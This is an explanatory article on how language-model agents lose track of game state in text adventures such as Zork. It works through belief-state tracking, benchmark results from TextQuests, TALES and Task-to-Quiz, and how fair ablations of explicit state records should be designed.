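# How language-model agents lose track of the world in text-based games, and whether explicit state records help

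## What does a player of a text game have to keep track of?

A text game is a computer game that describes its world in words and takes typed commands. Will Crowther wrote the best-known early one, *Adventure*, around 1975, and Infocom sold *Zork* and many others in the 1980s. The screen describes little beyond the room the player is in, so the player has to remember the rest or write it down. People who played the longer games often drew maps.

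Researchers now use language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, to play these games. An agent is a model run in a loop that reads each reply from the game and chooses the next command. Agents often lose track of the game world. They walk in circles, misremember where they dropped something, and act on information that never appeared in the game's replies. Several research groups have tried to fix this by building agents that keep notes outside the model. To judge whether the notes help, we need to know what correct notes would contain after each turn.

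### From typed command to reply

*Zork* opens in a field west of a white house, beside a small mailbox. If the player types `open mailbox`, the parser, the part of the program that reads commands, matches the words to an action. The game then updates its stored world and prints a line about a leaflet inside. If the player types `take leaflet`, the game replies only "Taken." In *TextWorld*, Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) point out that a game might give this same reply for a blue key and for a red apple, so the player has to remember the command to know what was taken. The player also has to remember how the rooms connect. Going north and then south may not lead back to the starting room, and one trapdoor in *Zork* locks behind the player.

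Most commands a player could type do nothing. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Interactive Fiction Games* that a 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word commands, and suggest that perhaps a hundred of them would change anything at a given moment.

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it, called the harness, has to supply the history each time. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 122 text-game tasks, keeps the harness as simple as possible. Its prompt tells the model in a few sentences to play for the highest score, answer with one short phrase, and try `help` when stuck. The harness then records the game's text as user messages and the commands as the model's replies. This growing conversation is the agent's only memory, and it must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can read at one time.

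*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for a brief line of reasoning with each command. The harness keeps both in the history and never shortens it, so the history can pass 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). But it discards any longer thinking the model did first. If the model works out in that thinking that a tunnel loops back, but leaves this out of the brief reasoning, it has to work it out again later.

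Small choices in the harness can outweigh other factors. The TALES harness forwards the model's reply to the game word for word. After giving their first command, several recent Claude models went on to write the game's next replies themselves and treated the invented text as fact, losing track of the actual game. Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of the 1,100 responses they audited from Claude Opus 4.8. Requiring the model to submit each command through a separate tool largely fixed the problem, raising its average peak score on matched games from 5.3% to 38.9%.

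### The games

Five environments recur in the experiments. The Infocom games are commercial adventures that can take a person more than 30 hours, and TextQuests uses 25 of them. Jericho, which Hausknecht and colleagues built, connects software agents to games written for human players, some by Infocom and some by hobbyists. It also lets researchers read the game's internal tree of objects and places. TextWorld generates new games with as many rooms, objects and steps as the researcher wants, and its engine always holds the complete state.

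ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), uses the TextWorld engine to simulate household chores such as finding an apple, heating it and putting it somewhere. Drawers and cabinets hide their contents until the agent opens them, and the only response to a failed command is "Nothing happens". ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), has ten locations and 30 tasks from elementary-school science. Things change while the player is doing something else. For example, a pot on a lit stove keeps heating, and an unwatered plant dies.

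### World state, observation and belief state

The world state is everything true in the game at a given moment, whether or not the player has seen it. An observation is the part of the world state that the game reports after a command. The belief state is what the player takes to be true or possible, given all the observations so far. Côté and colleagues use a simple example to show why the latest observation is not enough. A player who finds a locked blue chest needs to know whether they saw a blue key earlier, and that information may not be in the text on the screen.

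The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split a player of such a game into two parts. A state estimator updates the belief state after each observation, and a policy chooses the next action from the belief state alone. They take the belief state to be a probability for every possible state of the world, and the estimator computes it like this:

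$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

- $s$ is a state the world may have been in before the action, and $s'$ a state it may be in now.
- $b(s)$ is the probability the player gave to $s$ before acting, and $b'(s')$ the probability the player should give to $s'$ afterwards.
- $a$ is the action, and $o$ is the observation that came back.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$.
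- $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the chance of observing $o$ if action $a$ has led to $s'$.
- $\sum_s$ adds up the contributions of all the earlier states.
- $\propto$ means "in proportion to": at the end, the player divides all the results by their total so that they sum to 1.

The sum is a prediction of where the world has probably gone. Multiplying by $O$ then corrects the prediction against what the player saw.

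Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, and an agent that bumps into either end stays where it is. The agent starts by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each ordinary square, moves east, and does not see the goal. It can be on square 1 only if it began on square 1 or 2 and the move failed, which has a probability of 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.067. It can be on square 2 if it began on square 1 and the move succeeded, or on square 4 if it began there and pushed against the wall. Each of these has a probability of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The probability of being on the goal square drops to zero, because the agent would have recognised it. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total of 0.667 gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and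 4. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is on square 4 rises to 0.736.

Most text games involve much less chance than this, and the update often consists of ruling out possibilities. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in ALFWorld. If a mug could be in any of five closed cabinets, each starts with a probability of 20%. The agent opens one and finds no mug, so that cabinet drops to zero and the other four rise to 25%.

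Kaelbling and colleagues call a properly computed belief state a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the player's past adds any information about the present. In principle, then, a good enough record could replace the whole transcript. In practice, nobody can write out a probability for every state of *Zork*, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rooms and objects. Planning over belief states is even harder. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) cites results showing that the exact problem is PSPACE-hard with a fixed number of turns, so no known method stays fast as the game grows, and that with no limit on turns, no algorithm solves every case. Every record an agent keeps is therefore an approximation, including those compared in the experiments.

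### Five turns in a small house

A text game might be set in a house with four rooms. The kitchen is north of the hall, and the study is east of the kitchen. A door in the west wall of the hall is labeled CELLAR. The player starts in the hall, and their only task is to fetch the lantern from the cellar. A partner starts in the kitchen. The two see each other only when they are in the same room, and they have not yet spoken. The lantern stays in the cellar and the cellar door stays locked throughout.

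| Turn | Command | True state afterwards | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `go north` | Player and partner in the kitchen; key on the table | "Kitchen. A brass key lies on the table. Your partner is here. Exits lead south and east." |
| 2 | `go south` | Player in the hall; partner in the kitchen, holding the key | "Hall. An exit leads north. The cellar door is closed." |
| 3 | `open cellar door` | Player in the hall; partner in the study, holding the key | "The door is locked." |
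| 4 | `go north` | Player in the kitchen; partner in the study; key inside a vase there | "Kitchen. The table is bare. Exits lead south and east." |
| 5 | `go east` | Player and partner in the study; key still in the vase | "Study. A tall vase stands on a desk. Your partner is here. The only exit leads west." |

A correct record, using only what the player could know, looks like this:

| After turn | Rooms visited | Exits not yet tried | Held | Tasks left | What the partner has seen |
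| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Hall, kitchen | Cellar door; kitchen east | Nothing | Enter the cellar, fetch the lantern | The kitchen and the key on the table |
| 2 | Hall, kitchen | Cellar door; kitchen east | Nothing | The same | The same at turn 1; unknown since |
| 3 | Hall, kitchen | Kitchen east (cellar door tried, locked) | Nothing | Get a key (one was on the kitchen table at turn 1), unlock the door, fetch the lantern | No sign of having seen that the door is locked |
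| 4 | Hall, kitchen | Kitchen east | Nothing | Find the key, unlock the door, fetch the lantern | Probably where the key went |
| 5 | Hall, kitchen, study | None (cellar door still locked) | Nothing | Look in the vase or ask the partner; then unlock and fetch | The kitchen, the study and probably where the key is |

Leaving the key behind at turn 1 was unlucky but not a tracking failure, because the player had no reason yet to think the door was locked. How the player records the key matters more. After turn 2, the entry "the key is on the kitchen table" would be careless and already false. The correct entry is that the key was seen on the table at turn 1, with the partner standing next to it.

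Suppose the player thinks a key lying out of sight has a 30% chance of leaving the table on any turn. The probability that it is still there falls to 70% after turn 2, 49% after turn 3, and 34% before the player looks at turn 4. The game then prints "The table is bare", which it would never do if the key were there, so the belief update sets the table's probability to zero and raises that of every other possible place. Until then, a player who gives the table a reasonable probability may still walk to the wrong room, so not every wrong guess should be counted as a tracking error.

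The last column of the record holds first-order beliefs, which are the player's beliefs about what the partner knows. The partner saw the player in the kitchen at turn 1, and so may think the player still expects the key to be on the table. A player who works that out has a second-order belief, which is a belief about what the partner thinks the player knows.

### Four kinds of error

A player can go wrong in this house in four ways that call for different remedies.

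A player can lose track of the game by forgetting a fact. Suppose the player sees a key on a table at turn 1 and finds the door locked at turn 3. A player who has forgotten the key searches the house at random, even though its location is in the transcript from two turns earlier. A player can also fail to update an old fact, for example by reading at turn 4 that the table is bare and still typing `take key`.

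A player invents a fact when it believes something that no observation ever supported. At turn 3, for example, it might type `unlock door with key` because it believes it picked up the key at turn 1, when it had only seen the key. Phan and colleagues report that models make this mistake in long games.

The player may also lack information it has never seen. After turn 5, it cannot know that the key is in the vase because it has not looked inside. Better memory would not help, and a good record can at most list the vase as unexamined.

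Different errors can produce the same command, so researchers need the game's true state and the full log to tell the errors apart. Cui and colleagues replay each game and check every object the agent mentions. They count a hallucination if the object exists nowhere and no earlier reply mentioned it, a stale reference if it once appeared but no longer exists, and a scope violation if it is in a room the agent has visited and left. These labels describe where the object is, and researchers have to guess the cause. If a player types `take key` in the bare kitchen, the command fits none of the labels as worded, because the partner has taken the key to a room the player hasn't entered yet.

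In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) quiz the agent after the game. They store the world as facts such as in(apple, kitchen) and turn each into questions. Each question has a prerequisite, the minimum the agent must have done to be able to know the answer. If the agent never reached the kitchen, the correct response to "Where is the apple?" is that it cannot tell. This distinguishes never having looked from other errors, but it does not distinguish those errors from one another. In the house, the agent would be able to answer "Is the cellar door locked?" only after turn 3.

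### The forms a record can take

Explicit state is a belief state written down outside the model's weights and activations, which the agent reads before it acts. The least structured form is free text, such as "The key was on the kitchen table when I left, and my partner was there." Free text can also express uncertainty. For example, the agent in *Agent-BRACE* (2026) writes its beliefs as short, separate claims and labels each with a word from an ordered scale of likelihood.

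A record with fixed fields has the same slots every turn, like the columns of the second table above. A blank slot is visible, but a paragraph can omit the partner without anyone noticing. A map or graph stores rooms as points and exits as links between them, with objects attached to the places that hold them. Hausknecht and colleagues compare drawing such a map to the problem of a robot that must chart a building while working out its own location in it. They note that the hard part is telling whether a move succeeded and whether the room it led to is new.

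Finally, a program can store the state in variables and update them by rule. Such a symbolic tracker would add the key to the inventory whenever "Taken." follows `take key`, as reliably on turn 400 as on turn 4. Someone has to write the rules or generate them another way. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guide a search for small programs that select which parts of the history to keep.

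*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes a trade-off between free text, structured records and code. Language models read and write free text easily, but nothing in it enforces consistency or completeness. Structured records are easier to check. Code is the strictest and suits worlds whose rules can be stated exactly. Text games run on such rules, but the player sees only the prose, and a tracker whose rules misread a sentence will consistently store the wrong fact.

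### What a fair test has to hold constant

To show that a record helps, researchers usually run an ablation, comparing the agent's performance with and without the record. Both runs need the same model, games and number of turns. These controls are routine, but three others are easier to get wrong.

The most serious confound is extra information about the game. Cui and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, on TextWorld with their own bare prompt and with prompts from four other projects, which add command formats, game rules or a list of currently valid commands. The model scored 18% with the bare prompt and between 28% and 39% with the others, although nothing had improved its memory. A state record that lists the valid commands would raise the score in the same way. Hausknecht and colleagues ask researchers to report all such help, including access to the game's object tree and the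 ability to save and reload.

Agents that keep a record also differ in how much history they see. Some read the record along with the full transcript, and others read it in place of the transcript. The second design both adds a record and removes the transcript, so separating the two effects takes three runs: transcript alone, transcript with record, and record alone. A model that writes a summary every turn also produces more text before it acts, and Phan and colleagues found that models that use more computation per turn generally get further. A fair control would let the model write about as much without keeping a record.

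Kumar and colleagues run a nearly clean comparison. They freeze the model and vary only what it can look up in a separate tracking program. In the Memory version, a query about an object the agent has not found returns only that it has not been seen yet. In the Belief version, the same query returns the places where the object could still be. Belief did better, so listing where an object could still be helps beyond recording what has happened. But the starting list of places comes from ALFWorld's rules for where objects may appear. In one task the egg was in the garbage can, and an agent without the list ran out of turns, partly from searching places where the game never puts eggs. Some of the gain therefore comes from knowledge of the game that no player could have gathered by playing. Giving both versions the list at the start, and letting only one cross places off, would show how much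 of the gain comes from tracking.

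## Where do agents lose track in long adventure games?

The simplest baseline for testing whether a written record helps is an agent that has the full transcript but no map, notebook or other tool, as in TextQuests. If this agent misremembers something it has seen, the correct fact is still in the transcript.

### How TextQuests scores a game

Phan and colleagues run each model through 25 Infocom adventures twice, once without hints and once with the game's official hint booklet in the prompt, with a limit of 500 commands per game. The booklet gives increasingly explicit hints for each puzzle. For the dam in *Zork I*, the first hint is that the player can turn a bolt, the next is that this takes a wrench, and the one after that is that the player must activate the control panel. Another entry names the room with the right buttons. Both runs also include the text of the printed extras from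 the original game boxes, because some puzzles depend on them.

Infocom's own points are a poor measure of how close a player is to finishing, because the designers also awarded them for exploration and cleverness. TextQuests instead bases its progress score on how many checkpoints the agent reaches, where each checkpoint is something a player has to do to finish the game. The game also saves automatically after every command, so an agent can type `restore 120`, for example, to go back to step 120 and try something else.

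In the launch results from August 2025, GPT-5 led both settings, with 37.8% progress without clues and 71.2% with them. No model finished a single game without clues. With them, GPT-5 finished five of the 25. Five models also played on to 800 commands:

| Model | No clues, 500 commands | No clues, 800 commands | With clues, 500 commands | With clues, 800 commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
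| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 41.2% | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 35.7% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 25.4% | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 21.1% | 42.1% | 45.1% |

### The matchbook and the cliff

Phan and colleagues found that models playing *Zork I* lost track of a matchbook even with the whole history available. The models had left it in the Atlantis Room but later believed they had dropped it in the Studio, so a false memory had replaced a true one. An agent that then went to the Studio and typed `take matchbook` would commit what the TALES audit calls a scope violation.

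The other error comes from *Wishbringer*, where the player climbs a cliff and later has to get back down. Most models struggled with the descent, although they only had to reverse the moves they had made on the climb. For example, a player who climbed by going north, up and northwest would descend by going southeast, down and south. The agent has to find the climb in the transcript, read it backwards and flip each direction. An agent could reasonably doubt that this would work, because paths in these games do not always reverse, but trying it takes only a few commands, and the agent can restore an earlier save if it goes wrong. Phan and colleagues conclude that models have trouble building and using a mental map. That is probably right, though a model that never looked back at the climb would fail in the same way.

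The same models often got stuck walking in loops. As the history grew, they also became more likely to repeat earlier commands than to make new plans, possibly because a longer transcript contains more of the model's own past behavior to copy. Observers had already noticed the same tendency when Gemini 2.5 played *Pokémon*. If so, keeping the whole history has a drawback as well as a benefit, and an agent that read a short record instead might loop less.

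Every leading model also struggled with the maze in *Zork I*. Its rooms share one description, "a maze of twisty little passages, all alike", so the player cannot tell from the text which room they are in. The four-square example in the previous section posed the same problem on a much smaller scale. A standard solution is to drop a different object in each room and draw a map. This requires little cleverness, so the maze is close to a pure test of state tracking.

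Phan and colleagues describe these errors with words like "often" and "most" but do not count them. Their examples show that strong models made such mistakes in 2025 even with the answer in their prompt. The examples do not show how many checkpoints the models missed because of these mistakes.

### Asking a model to read a map

Chatbots have had trouble with navigation from the start. In 2023 Tsai and colleagues had ChatGPT play *Zork I*. It did poorly, at about the level of earlier game-playing systems. They found that it could not build a model of the game world, either by playing or by reading a guide, and could not work out the purpose of each step as the game went on.

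Several of the same researchers then built a test in which the model does not play the game. MANGO, which Ding and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 53 mazes from text games. The model reads a walkthrough, which lists moves and the game's replies and covers every location but not every possible path. It then answers two types of question about the map.

The small house from the previous section illustrates both kinds of question. Suppose the walkthrough starts in the hall, goes north to the kitchen and then east to the study. A destination question gives a starting point and some moves, and asks where the player ends up. If the player goes north and then east from the hall, the answer is the study, which the model can find by following the walkthrough. A route question gives the two ends and asks for the moves. To get from the study to the hall, the player goes west and then south.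 The walkthrough doesn't include that trip, so the model has to reverse the moves, as on the *Wishbringer* cliff.

Ding and colleagues consider such questions easy for people, yet GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, did poorly on them. The test has no hard puzzles or step limit and requires no exploration, so none of these can explain its errors. MANGO is therefore evidence that the mapping problem is real and separate from the rest of the game. It is weak evidence of how large the problem is today, because current models would very likely do much better.

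### Newer chatbots in *Zork*

*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested more recent chatbots on *Zork I*: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Each chatbot could see the full conversation and had up to 500 moves. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 of the 350 points, and the models averaged below 10% of the total.

These percentages are not comparable with those from TextQuests. Gerrits scored runs with the game's own points, which TextQuests avoids, and ended a run when the player died, whereas a TextQuests agent can restore an earlier save. Opus 4.1, an older Claude model, made 33.9% progress on TextQuests without clues, but Gerrits's lower figure for a newer Claude model does not show that Claude got worse.

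Gerrits also compared two prompts. The short one contained little more than a statement that the chatbot was playing *Zork* and an instruction to reply with a command. The long one drew on the original manual and included the goal, a list of useful commands, a warning that going north and then south may not lead back to the same room, and advice to keep a mental map. Scores were about the same with either prompt. Extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, did not visibly help either.

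This result is very weak evidence against the idea that agents need a written map, because it mainly tested the effect of advising them to keep one. The long prompt gave that advice, but both prompts required the chatbot to reply with only the command, so the agent had no place in its replies to write a map down.

The sample is also small, with five runs for each combination of model and prompt, which Gerrits acknowledges is too few to rule out a difference. In a game where one unlucky fight can end a run, a moderate improvement could easily fail to show up in five runs. So the result need not contradict the TextQuests finding that more computation per turn generally helps.

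In the logs, every chatbot began *Zork* by opening the mailbox and reading the leaflet inside. ChatGPT later went back several times to try to open the mailbox again and found it empty. It also entered long series of similar commands elsewhere, which explains why it played for a long time but scored lowest. Gerrits attributes this to a lack of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

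An agent can loop without having lost track. A player who remembers that the mailbox is empty may check it again after running out of ideas, since checking takes only one command and games sometimes put new things in old places. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could stop the agent just before the command and ask what it expects to find. Claude sometimes replied "I give up" when it seemed to be going in circles, so it had at least some ability to notice that it was stuck.

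Two episodes with Claude Opus 4.5 show how failures of memory and planning can be hard to tell apart. In the maze, Claude dropped objects to mark its path. Gerrits considers this redundant because the chatbot could retrace its steps from the conversation. That criticism seems wrong, because retracing works only if the passages reverse, and the long prompt included a warning that they may not. Marking the rooms was a sensible way to distinguish them. But in one run Claude made the mistake of using its lantern as a marker, and it later walked into a dark area without a light. Either it forgot that the lantern was gone, or it never considered that it would need a light.

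The second episode involves a chimney from the Studio up to the kitchen, which the player can climb only with a light load. Claude dropped a painting and a bag and went up with the sword and lantern. It reached the trophy case, where treasures earn points, with no treasure to put in it. It then opened a trap door and went down to fetch what it had left behind. The trap door slammed shut, and someone barred it from above. Claude had already seen this trap door close when it used it earlier in the game.

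Claude remembered correctly where it had left the painting but lost track of how the trap door behaves. A record with a line like "the trap door locks behind you" might have prevented this, but a list of object locations would not have. Even then, Claude would have needed a plan for bringing the treasures up the chimney in smaller loads, and it never tried one in the moves that followed.

Gerrits suggests that larger models or more training data probably won't fix such failures, but the TextQuests results suggest otherwise. GPT-5 made more than twice as much progress as GPT-5 mini without clues (37.8% against 15.9%), and Llama 4 Maverick made nearly twice as much as the smaller Llama 4 Scout (9.2% against 4.8%). Such large differences within model families suggest that much of the weakness is a matter of degree.

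### How much of a low score is lost state?

Nobody has directly measured where agents lose track, but comparing the different TextQuests settings gives a rough estimate for GPT-5. Without the hint booklets and with 500 commands, it fell 62 percentage points short of finishing. Adding the booklets recovered 33 of those points, and another 300 commands recovered 4 more, leaving a gap of about 25 points.

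The step limit therefore explains little, because the models were mostly stuck by step 500. GPT-5 without clues gained an average of 7.6 points per 100 commands up to the limit, and only 1.1 per 100 after it. The other four models also gained little from the additional commands.

Puzzle difficulty explains a lot more, at least for the strongest models. We can't attribute all 33 points to it, though, because hints can also make up for poor memory or exploration. The hint that sends the player to a particular room for the dam's buttons helps both a player who never found the room and one who found it and forgot. A hint about the wrench, however, doesn't help an agent that has forgotten where it left the wrench. To pass most checkpoints, an agent must both know what to do and keep track of the game state, so the contributions of these causes can't simply be added together.

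A comparison between models gives a better view of the part that hints cannot fix. Grok 3 mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost level without clues:

| Model | No clues | With clues | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 14.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 points |

All three received the same booklets, so the difference must come from how they used them. That includes finding the relevant hint in a very long prompt, recognizing the situation it applies to, and getting the right object to the right room. Losing track would hurt at each of these steps, but so would weak reading or planning, and the scores alone cannot separate these causes. Llama 4 Scout, which came last in the launch results, made 7.7% progress even with the hints in its prompt, so hard puzzles can hardly have been its main problem.

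Agents also do better when they can restore old saves. After 500 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did more than 10% better with this ability than without it, and Grok 3 mini did 6% better. Infocom games let a player get into a position from which they can no longer win, for instance by wasting something they will need later. Agents without saves therefore miss some of their progress because of one bad decision they cannot undo. However, restoring probably makes it harder to keep track of the game. If an agent restores step 120 after playing to step 150, and the harness never shortens the history, the prompt still contains thirty turns that never happened in the current game. The agent has to remember what it learned in those turns but disregard what it did. For example, if it picked up a key at step 130, it no longer has the key but knows where to find it.

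The harness can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to the game, as it did when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own continuations in TALES. Researchers should check that a model was reading the game's actual output before concluding that it cannot keep track of a world.

An agent can also fail because it explored too little, rather than because it forgot something. Its checkpoint-based progress score will be the same whether it never entered the room with the wrench or found the wrench and lost track of it. Tests that question an agent about what it has had the chance to observe can distinguish these two failures.

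Hard puzzles were probably the largest single obstacle for GPT-5. Lost state probably accounted for some of the last 25 points and an unknown part of the 33 that hints recovered. For weaker models, more of the difficulty was in carrying out solutions they had already been given.

### Memorized walkthroughs

*Zork* and the other Infocom games are about forty years old, and fans have published complete solutions to them. A model trained on these solutions may know things about a game that it has not discovered by playing. In *Zork I*, Claude Opus 4.5 remarked that the maze "has a specific solution" and then proposed to explore it systematically. Gerrits points out that systematic exploration would be unnecessary if the model really knew the solution.

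An agent could know a game's solution by heart and still score badly because it lost its place. Gerrits acknowledges that the chatbots may have seen walkthroughs, but is therefore wrong to argue that their low scores suggest little or no contamination. A walkthrough lists commands that work from one starting point in one order. After a wrong turn, an agent can use the rest only if it knows where it is and which steps it has completed. *Zork* also has a thief who steals the player's belongings, and no one writing a list in advance can know what he will take.

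Memorization also complicates the definition of an invented fact. In *Zork I*, a rug in the living room covers the trap door. A model might type `move rug` because it reasoned that rugs hide things, or because it remembers this one. If it believes in the trap door before moving the rug, the belief is true but unsupported by anything it has observed in this game. Checking only for false beliefs would miss this case, while checking for unsupported beliefs would count it as an error even though it helps the player. Memorization can also do harm, for example when the model assumes it has already opened a door because the walkthrough opens it early on.

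The setting with clues reduces this problem because every model gets the solutions, so prior knowledge of them helps less. Another approach is to use games that nobody has written about. TALES contains both generated games, such as those from TextWorld, and games that people wrote for entertainment. In its early results from 2025, the leading agents did well on the generated games, but none reached 15% on the games written by people.

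If memorized solutions were driving the scores, we would expect agents to do better on the human-written games, because many of those have published walkthroughs and the generated games have none. Agents do worse on them, so memorization was not enough to overcome whatever makes them hard. The human-written games are longer, and their puzzles rely more on jokes, guesswork and odd uses of objects. The gap shows that success in a short generated game does not carry over to them, but it does not show which of these differences is responsible. A more direct test of memorization would be to rewire the *Zork* maze, or move its treasures to different rooms, and leave the puzzles alone. An agent that relies on memorized solutions should then do worse, while one that tracks what it sees should do about as well as before.

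### How far have models moved since?

All the launch scores on TextQuests come from models that are now more than a year old. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose researchers developed the benchmark, has since added it to a public dashboard. The Center runs the models itself so that all of them take the same tests, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The dashboard's text index covers text adventures, coding, systems administration, expert reasoning, and abstract reasoning. A separate risk index uses TextQuests to measure how likely a model is to take intentionally harmful actions in the games.

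When the dashboard appeared, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the text index and Claude Opus 4.5 second. The index averages scores for very different skills, so a model can rise on it by getting better at coding while still walking in circles in *Zork*. To assess state tracking, readers need to look at the TextQuests score separately and check whether the model had clues. GPT-5's scores with and without clues differed by 33 points, more than most models differed from each other.

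At least one result suggests progress on a game that was not in any old walkthrough. The LessWrong post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a small adventure that its author built in April as a personal test for new models. The game has ten rooms, and the player has to collect a brass, a silver and a gold key to unlock the last door. In the hardest puzzle, the player finds a handle in one room, carries it to a crank in another, and uses the crank to rotate a third. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 was the first to finish the game in the author's tests.

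A rotating room can mislead an agent that keeps a careless map, because turning the room can make a correct entry about its exits false. The author had published earlier articles about the game, so some information about it was already public, and the author also designed the agent's harness. We can't tell from one win whether Claude Opus 5 or the harness made the difference. To find out, someone would have to run the older models in the same harness, and Claude Opus 5 without it.

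## Do agents forget, or do they fail to look?

Progress scores cannot show whether an agent forgot a fact or never looked for it. Task-to-Quiz, which Liu and colleagues released in January 2026, is meant to tell the two apart. The agent first runs errands, then answers questions about the house. In a forerunner, *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (2019), agents instead explored TextWorld games to find the answers to questions.

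### How Task-to-Quiz works

Liu and colleagues generate each house in TextWorld. They lock 40% of the doors or containers, make sure the player can still solve the game, and add objects and keys that no task requires.

They then choose tasks that together lead through the whole house. A program lists every room and object the player can reach and creates a candidate task for each, along with a sample solution. Fetching an apple from the kitchen, for example, might take the player through the living room and bedroom and involve opening a chest. The program first picks the task whose solution covers the most rooms, objects and interactions, then repeatedly adds the task that covers the most of what remains, until everything is covered. Objects and interactions count for more than rooms, which favors tasks that involve more than walking. The agent plays each task as a separate game in the same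 house.

The questions come from the game's stored facts, and each has a prerequisite, sometimes in several parts, for knowing the answer. For "Is the apple in the chest?", the agent must have visited the kitchen and opened the chest. If a program finds both actions in the agent's log, the correct answer is "yes". If the agent walked past the closed chest, the correct answer is "non-answerable", and "yes" counts as wrong. The quiz score is the percentage of all questions, including the unanswerable ones, that the agent gets right.

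There are five types of question:

- Location: where an object is.
- Connectivity: whether the player can walk from one place to another.
- Direction: which way one room lies from another.
- Match: which key fits which lock.
- Property: whether a door or container is open, closed or locked. The agent may have to try it to find out.

The full set has 30 houses, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. The ten easiest houses have three to five rooms and the ten hardest have 16 to 20. Sample solutions to the tasks average fewer than six commands, even in the largest houses.

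### Good players with poor quiz scores

Liu and colleagues tested four models. They also tested three of them with general-purpose memory systems, which store notes and retrieve them later. Without a memory system, the prompts for these three models contained the full history.

| Model | Memory system | Task success | Quiz score | Property questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 68.75% | 50.23% | 35.93% |
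| GLM-4.6 | None | 61.16% | 52.41% | 35.65% |
| GLM-4.6 | Mem0 | 39.29% | 46.21% | 28.41% |
| GLM-4.6 | LangMem | 51.34% | 51.65% | 30.08% |
| GLM-4.6 | A-MEM | 42.86% | 48.30% | 27.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 63.84% | 54.25% | 27.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mem0 | 43.30% | 52.41% | 28.97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | LangMem | 54.46% | 52.36% | 27.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A-MEM | 45.54% | 54.55% | 30.36% |
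| Qwen3-32B | None | 34.38% | 58.55% | 43.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | Mem0 | 18.30% | 54.96% | 42.90% |
| Qwen3-32B | LangMem | 27.68% | 56.63% | 44.01% |
| Qwen3-32B | A-MEM | 18.30% | 60.29% | 46.52% |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but scored 8 points lower on the quiz. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the easy houses, 85% in the medium ones and 43% in the hard ones, but its quiz scores varied much less, at 58%, 50% and 51%. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent understands about its world.

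Every agent did worst or nearly worst on property questions. GPT-5.1 answered 62.52% of location questions correctly but only 35.93% of property questions. An agent can often learn where something is by entering a room, but it has to try to open a box to learn that it is locked. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the agents' main problem is too little exploration rather than poor retrieval from memory.

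### Why the quiz cannot settle the question

That conclusion does not follow from the scores. An agent that never touched the box gets full credit for answering "non-answerable", so failing to look does not by itself lower its score. A low score on properties therefore means that the agent either saw the evidence and still answered wrongly, or had no evidence and guessed. Guessing is a failure of grounding, because the agent invents a fact. The agent would guess less often if it explored more, or if it said "I don't know" when it lacked evidence.

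An agent can score higher by seeing less. Suppose two agents each get half of the answerable questions right and recognize 80% of the unanswerable ones. The first has seen the evidence for 90 questions out of 100, so it gets 45 of those right and 8 of the other 10, for a score of 53%. The second has seen the evidence for only 50, so it gets 25 of those right and 40 of the other 50, for a score of 65%. An agent that stayed in the first room and answered "non-answerable" to every question would score higher than both.

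Qwen3-32B fits this pattern. It completed the fewest tasks, which probably means it saw less of the houses, and it had the highest quiz scores. The highest score in the table, 60.29%, came from a version that completed only 18.30% of its tasks. GLM-4.6's flat quiz scores could have the same cause, because an agent that fails more tasks in a large house has probably left more of it unseen.

To check this, readers would need to know how many questions were unanswerable for each model. The appendix to Task-to-Quiz compares accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, but its text does not give these counts. It does confirm that the problem exists. Liu and colleagues report that on direction and connectivity questions, models often had not seen the places involved and were frequently right because they answered "non-answerable". On property questions, models did poorly whether or not the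 question was answerable, so they made mistakes about boxes they had tried as well as boxes they had not.

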